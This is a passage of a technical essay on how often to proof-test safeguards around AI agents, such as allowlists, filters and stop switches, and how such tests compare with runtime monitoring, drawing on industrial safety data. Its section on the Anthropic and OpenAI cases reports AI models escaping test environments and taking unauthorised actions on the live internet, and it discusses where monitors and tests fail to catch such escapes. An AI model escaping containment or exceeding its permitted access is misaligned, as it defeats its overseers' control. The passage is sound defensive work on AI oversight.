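| ISO 14119 (2013), rarely opened guards | Every month for PL e, every 12 months for PL d | The interlock responds correctly when the guard opens | Yes, on an AI-controlled machine |
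| Notified bodies' guidance, press brakes | At power-on, at mode changes, and after one or eight hours | Enough friction to stop in time under the worst conditions | Yes, on an AI-controlled machine |
| RTS 6, automated trading | Every year, and after substantial changes | Controls withstand twice the six-month peak | Yes, around trading algorithms |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No binding interval | No binding criterion | In its scope, but not its focus |
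| Anthropic's practices | Before every cyber evaluation | No connection except to the model's interface | In test environments |
| OpenAI's announcement | "Continuously", once the automation exists | Not stated | In research environments |

The first three entries in the last column are inferences. These rules cover the protective equipment, which does the same job whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI system controls the machine.

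The brake test takes place several times a day and the trading test once a year, although both protect against fast systems. This is probably partly because a machine can test its own brake at the start of a shift, while the yearly validation takes up the time of risk managers, auditors and directors. Trading firms also monitor their algorithms in real time, so they do not depend on the yearly test alone.

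The cost of testing the purchasing agent's allowlist is closer to that of the brake test. If the company tested the allowlist yearly, it would be copying the trading rule's schedule without having the staff who watch the screens.

### A schedule for the purchasing agent

No single rule in the table fits an agent that buys drill bits, but the company can combine them. The brake guidance supplies the occasions for a test, the process industry supplies the maximum interval and the trading rule supplies the load test:

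| Occasion | Test | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Every restart of the agent | One permitted and one forbidden request | Brake tests, light curtains |
| Every change to the model, tools, permissions or gateway | Full test of each safeguard the change could affect | Brake tests, RTS 6 |
| At most 15 days after the last pass | Full test of the allowlist | IEC 61511 |
| Once a year | Filter and stop switch at the agent's highest possible speed | RTS 6 |
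| Once a year | Phone call to the people who may stop the agent, at night and without warning | RTS 6 |

The company could enforce the 15-day limit as Collier recommends for guards, by giving the agent credentials that expire. The test system would renew them only after a pass. If the script crashed or nobody ran it, the agent would stop placing orders and the workshop would complain. The company would have to deny the agent access to the renewal function. A second employee should also review any change to the script, because a version that renewed the credentials without running the test would look like a series of passes.

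## Does periodic testing find what runtime monitoring misses?

The purchasing company now has a test schedule and a dashboard that runs continuously, and a manager could reasonably ask whether it needs both. Most of what engineers know about this comes from oil and gas platforms, though two incidents at AI developers provide a little direct evidence. The purchasing agent's figures are invented, and the comparison of the two methods for its safeguards is based on reasoning.

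### What a quiet log means

If the gateway's log contains no blocked requests for three months, the agent may have tried nothing forbidden, the allowlist may be broken, or the agent's traffic may be bypassing the gateway. The log looks the same in all three cases. Monitoring records only what happens, so it provides little evidence about whether a rarely needed safeguard works. A proof test provides that evidence by sending a request the gateway should block and checking whether it does.

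Suppose there is a 6% chance that the allowlist is already broken when the quarter begins. With two forbidden attempts a year, a working allowlist has a 61% chance of blocking nothing in three months, while a broken one is certain to block nothing. A quarter with no blocked requests therefore raises the chance that the allowlist is broken from 6% to about 9.5%. If the company instead sends a forbidden request that would reveal 80% of failures, and the gateway blocks it, the chance falls from 6% to about 1.3%.

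A period without blocks is stronger evidence of failure when demands are frequent. If the account-number filter faces 100 demands a year, an alert after 17 days without a block would give about one false alarm a year. If the filter stopped working altogether, it would miss about four account numbers before the alert, compared with 12 or 13 under quarterly tests. This kind of alert is useless for the allowlist, because even a working allowlist has a one in twenty chance of going 18 months without a block.

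Counting blocks also reveals only large failures. If the filter misses the 5% of messages with Austrian account numbers, its yearly count falls from 100 to 95. The count varies by about ten from year to year, so nobody would notice the drop.

### Faults that come and go

Suppose the gateway lets everything through for two minutes every night while it reloads its rules. A test at a random time has a 1 in 720 chance of falling in that gap. Testing every 15 days would give the company about a 3% chance of finding the fault within a year, and even daily tests would give only 40%. A test at nine every morning would never find it. A monitor that records how many rules are active could reveal the fault on the first night.

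Periodic tests can also miss the filter's timeouts, because a short test message may never cause one. A counter records every timeout. Monitoring works between tests too, so it could have ended the March bypass much sooner.

These advantages disappear if nobody acts on the alerts. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The warnings were about the quality of training tasks, but an engineer could dismiss a gateway alert in the same way.

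### Diagnostic coverage

Runtime monitoring enters the calculation of the test interval through diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that monitoring reveals by itself. Tests or real demands have to reveal the rest:

silent failure rate = (1 − diagnostic coverage) × dangerous failure rate

The rate of 0.5 silent failures a year that the company assumed for its allowlist is the result of this formula. It might come from two dangerous failures a year and a diagnostic coverage of 75%. Better monitoring would allow a longer test interval for the same target:

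| Diagnostic coverage | Silent failures a year | Longest test interval for a PFD of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3.7 days |
| 60% | 0.8 | 9 days |
| 75% | 0.5 | 15 days |
| 90% | 0.2 | 37 days |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1 year |

The intervals are valid only if someone deals with each alert almost immediately. With 75% coverage, monitoring detects 1.5 failures a year. If each alert sits in a mailbox for five days, those failures alone leave the allowlist open for 7.5 days a year, about twice what a target PFD of 0.01 allows.

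According to Lundteigen and Rausand, IEC 61508 sorts diagnostic coverage into four bands: below 60%, 60% to 90%, 90% to 99%, and 99% or more. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives estimates of coverage for real equipment, based mainly on Norwegian oil and gas facilities. Its table includes position switches, which signal whether something has reached a given position, and transmitters, which send a continuous reading.

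| Device | Dangerous failures per million hours | Diagnostic coverage | Silent failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position switch | 1.2 | 5% | 1.1 |
| Pressure transmitter | 1.36 | 65% | 0.48 |
| Flow transmitter | 4.0 | 65% | 1.4 |
| Level transmitter | 6.3 | 70% | 1.9 |

The level transmitter has the highest coverage in this table and also the most silent failures, because it fails dangerously about five times as often as the switch. A high coverage percentage on a monitoring product's data sheet is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how often the safeguard fails.

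The difference between the switch and the transmitters is probably due to their signals. A pressure reading changes all the time, so a computer can compare it with a second instrument and detect when it freezes. A switch that has been in one position for a year sends the same signal whether it works or is stuck. The agent's allowlist resembles the switch in this respect.

These coverage figures rest partly on expert judgement and manufacturers' certificates. Failure rates can also change considerably between editions of the handbook. Its rate of silent failures for level transmitters is more than double the rate in the 2013 edition. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to more operational data and the difficulty of measuring levels.

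The company can't estimate its diagnostic coverage from monitoring alone, because the failures that monitoring misses don't appear in the monitoring records. Suppose that over four years monitoring reveals six dangerous failures of the allowlist and tests reveal another two. The best estimate of coverage is 75%, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%. Coverage could also be lower if both methods missed some failures.

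### When both methods find the same failures

Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?*, an article by a safety engineer at exida, compares two devices that each have 100 dangerous failures in a given period. The same proof test, which can detect 72 of the 100, is run on both:

| | Weak diagnostics | Strong diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that diagnostics reveal | 10 | 90 |
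| Silent failures that remain | 90 | 10 |
| Silent failures that the proof test reveals | 72 | 2 |
| Test coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Failures that neither reveals | 18 | 8 |

The second device is much safer, even though its test coverage is much lower. Coverage falls because the diagnostics have already found 70 of the 72 failures that the test could detect. A company that improves its monitoring therefore has to recalculate its test coverage, because the old 80% doesn't apply to the remaining failures.

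According to the article, testing for the same failures as the diagnostics takes time and achieves little. For the purchasing agent, reading the gateway's settings by hand every 15 days adds little if a script already checks them every few minutes. The company should spend that time testing for failures the script can't detect, for instance by sending requests over other types of connection.

Some duplication is still useful because the monitor can also fail silently. If the script that compares the settings stops running, the rate of silent failures could rise from 0.5 to as much as 2 a year. With tests every 15 days, the average PFD would be about 0.04 instead of 0.01. The company can test the script by adding a harmless extra line to a copy of the settings and checking that the alert reaches the engineer on duty.

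An alert is also a good time to run a full proof test. A safeguard can have two faults at once, and the engineer who repairs the one that caused the alert may leave the other in place. For example, the gateway may crash, which everyone notices, and restart with a rule that someone wrongly added the week before.

### Which method finds which failure, and how soon

The next table applies both methods to six failures, with at least one from each of the five routes to silent failure. It assumes that the company compares live and approved settings every few minutes, counts blocks and timeouts, and fully tests each safeguard at least once every 15 days. Because the safeguards are invented, the times are estimates based on how each failure works, not measurements.

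| Failure | Monitoring | Proof test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves a bypass on or a limit raised | Within minutes, if the comparison includes that setting | At the next test |
| The stop switch's access token expires | Before it happens, if someone has listed the token | At the next press of the button |
| The filter lets messages through when it times out | At the first timeout, if someone reads the count | Only if the tester delays the filter or loads it heavily |
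| A new tool bypasses the safeguard | Only with records from outside the safeguard | Only if the tester knows about the tool |
| A new model writes account numbers differently | After about two weeks, from the fall in blocks | At the next test, if the messages come from the new model |
| The contact in the stop button wears out | Never, unless current flows through it all the time | At the next press of the button |

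Monitoring finds changed settings faster than tests do, and it is much better at catching timeouts. Tests are better at finding faults in parts that do nothing until an emergency, such as the button. Chemical plants have a similar problem with valves. According to Chemical Processing, slow response and some leaks may only show up in a test during a shutdown.

The new tool is the hardest case, because the order system's log doesn't include marketplace orders and a tester who hasn't heard of the marketplace won't send a test order there. The company could compare every payment on its bank statement with its approved orders. The first marketplace purchase would then show up as a payment with no matching order. This is also monitoring, but it checks for unapproved payments, which the safeguard is meant to prevent, so it works even if nobody knows how the purchase was made.

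### Probes that run every few minutes

A script could send a forbidden request every five minutes. It would supply a known demand, as a proof test does, but it would run around the clock like monitoring. Engineers have rules for deciding whether such a check counts as a proof test or as monitoring, because the classification affects the calculation of the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

According to Risknowlogy's *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test*, a diagnostic test must run automatically and frequently, detect failures that matter to the safety function, and trigger an automatic safe response such as an alarm or a shutdown. A test that misses any of these conditions is a proof test. For example, a control unit that automatically closes a shutdown valve partway once a month is running a proof test, because once a month is not frequent enough.

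Ottermo and colleagues cite a suggestion that an automated test should run at least 100 times as often as demands come. That means every 1.8 days for the allowlist, which has two demands a year, and every 53 minutes for the filter, which has 100. They add that diagnostics for equipment that rarely has to act normally run every few minutes or seconds, so the factor of 100 is a minimum.

Lundteigen and Rausand mention a stricter condition in IEC 61508. For some calculations, a diagnostic counts only if detection and repair together take less than the process safety time, which is roughly the time between the start of a dangerous situation and the harm. If suppliers let the company cancel an order within an hour, a probe of the payment limit every ten minutes could meet this condition, as long as someone can repair the limit or stop the agent in the remaining time. No probe could meet it for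 the account-number filter, because the harm occurs as soon as the message leaves.

By these rules, the five-minute request is a diagnostic test if the agent pauses automatically whenever the request gets through, but not if the result is only logged, however often the request runs.

The company must not count the same request as both its five-minute probe and its 15-day test. Suppose the probe reveals 80% of the allowlist's silent failures, which lowers the rate of undetected ones from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. Repeating the same request every 15 days can't find any of the remaining failures, since those are the ones it misses. The test's coverage of them is zero, and the average PFD keeps rising until someone runs a fuller test. A full test every 15 days, with other addresses and types of connection, would hold the average PFD at about 0.002.

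Frequent probes also help the company tell when a quiet log is a sign of failure. A probe every five minutes produces 288 blocks a day. If the log contains fewer, the probe, the gateway or the log has stopped working, and someone should find out which. The company has to separate these blocks from real ones and should not alert the engineer on duty to each one. The 15-day test can still include the alert that a person has to answer.

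### The Anthropic and OpenAI cases

A connection probe before each run would almost certainly have found the direct internet connection in one of Anthropic's test environments, though probably not the path through stored credentials in another. Monitoring that detects an opening only when a model uses it has far fewer chances to find one. Models got outside their test environments in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, though some of the 141,006 may have taken place in properly sealed environments.

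Anthropic has since added a monitor that would be more likely to catch a model on either path. It is a learned classifier that responds when a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries aggressively to escape. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Connection probes cannot detect misuse of a connection that is meant to be open. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A probe would have found the connection open, as intended, and only a check on what the model did with it could have helped.

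Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A proof test covers only the routes its designers know about, so a routine test of the intended block could have passed. Monitoring on a separate machine can record an escape by an unknown route if it logs every connection that leaves the building, but someone still has to notice the unusual one.

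OpenAI responded with wider monitoring, stronger isolation and more testing. Its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs and other uses in which models work with tools. The company now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Because this monitoring examines the models' behaviour, it is a much bigger undertaking than a health check on a gateway. A connection probe needs almost no resources by comparison, so there is good reason to run one even if it would catch only the simpler openings.

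### How failures come to light on oil and gas platforms

Industrial field records are far more extensive than these few AI cases. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, covering three to four years at each. They met staff from each site for three to five days and classified every failure by how it was discovered, what the equipment failed to do and why.

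They found 800 dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not revealed, among about 14,200 devices. Some examples:

| Equipment | Devices | Silent failures | Average time between silent failures per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 10 years |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 11 years |
| Level transmitters | 346 | 54 | 26 years |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 100 years |
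| Smoke detectors | 3,945 | 41 | 365 years |

This is good evidence that monitoring misses many dangerous failures, at least in valves and sensors. It is weaker evidence that tests find them, because the 800 include failures discovered when the equipment was needed in actual operation. Hauge and colleagues say tests typically reveal the failures that monitoring misses, but their totals don't separate failures found by tests from those found in operation.

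Hauge and colleagues counted 266 silent failures of shutdown valves, excluding valves on the pipelines to and from the platforms. The valve closed too slowly in 153 cases, did not move as required in 100, and leaked after closing in 13. A test that only checked whether the valve eventually closed would have missed more than half of these. A test of the company's stop switch could likewise miss a slow stop if the tester checked only that the agent stopped, without timing it.

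Some faults had been there since installation. Eleven valves were of a type that opens on failure, when they needed to be a type that closes. On one facility, ten pipeline valves closed properly at normal pressure but not at low pressure, which is when they were supposed to close. These valves would have kept passing regular tests at normal pressure.

Hauge and colleagues describe groups of failures whose shared cause nobody had recognised, even after several alarms or repeated tests had revealed the same type of failure. Their estimate of β, the share of failures that also disable a second device, is 12% for shutdown valves, up from 5% in the 2013 handbook. In two-layer protection, failures with a shared cause therefore dominate even more than in the earlier calculation, which used 10%.

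Other records are less useful for comparing the methods. The Norwegian risk-level project RNNP covers many offshore facilities, but Ottermo and colleagues point out that its data come mainly from functional tests and normally leave out failures found in other ways. The data therefore can't show what share of failures tests find, and RNNP's failure rates may be too low for equipment such as valves and fire doors, whose faults people also find between tests. The handbooks of OREDA, an oil and gas data-sharing project, record how equipment failed and how serious the failure was. Ottermo and colleagues used them partly to estimate how many failures are dangerous.

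A related problem arises with emergency diesel generators at nuclear power stations. Most of their recorded failures are found in tests, but the generators also start far more often for tests than for real power losses. Tests would therefore find most of the failures even if they were not especially good at finding faults.

Goff's survey of British pipeline valves does separate tests from other demands, with about two thirds of the failures found by tests and the rest occurring in use. If the tests were perfect, the earlier formula for whether a test or a demand comes first would give that split only with about 0.9 demands per test. That is possible, because these valves may also close during ordinary shutdowns. Alternatively, the tests may have missed some faults that then showed up in use. The shares alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

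### An experiment with planted faults

Field records do not show how many faults both methods missed. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting the faults, a technique engineers call fault injection. For safeguards around AI agents, the experiment could use copies of a system like the purchasing agent, connected only to dummy suppliers and test mailboxes.

Each copy would receive one silent fault, such as a raised limit, an expired token, a filter that fails open or a tool that bypasses the gateway. The experimenter would then assign the copies to one of three arms:

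- monitoring alone;
- proof tests alone, every 15 days;
- both.

Each copy would run for 90 days, and the experimenter would record whether and when anyone found the fault and how many forbidden actions got through first. The number of forbidden actions matters most, because a month-long fault in the allowlist may do no harm, while one in the filter may let eight account numbers through. Every arm would replay the same recorded agent actions, so differences in the results would come from the detection methods.

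The experimenter would need about 80 faults in each arm to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting the same 80 faults in all three arms would allow a fault-by-fault comparison and probably give a clearer result for the same effort. Some copies should contain no fault, to measure how often each method raises a false alarm.

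The people who choose the faults should not also design the tests or the monitoring, or they will choose faults that somebody has already thought to look for. Staff who respond to the alerts shouldn't know which copies are faulty, and they should receive alerts at a realistic rate, because someone who gets thirty a day in an experiment will treat them differently from someone who gets one a month. A realistic rate probably means running a few copies at a time over a year or more.

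The results would also need weighting. If forgotten bypasses make up half of real failures but only a tenth of the planted faults, each planted bypass should count nine times as much as each other fault. The company could estimate the weights from its change records and past failures, though for most companies the weights will be rough guesses. The planted faults should also include intermittent ones, since leaving them out would favour the tests.

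If the copies with both methods did little better than those with monitoring alone, the company could proof-test only the stop button and the monitors. If the tests found many faults that monitoring missed, the company would know which ones, and it could turn the least demanding of those tests into five-minute probes.
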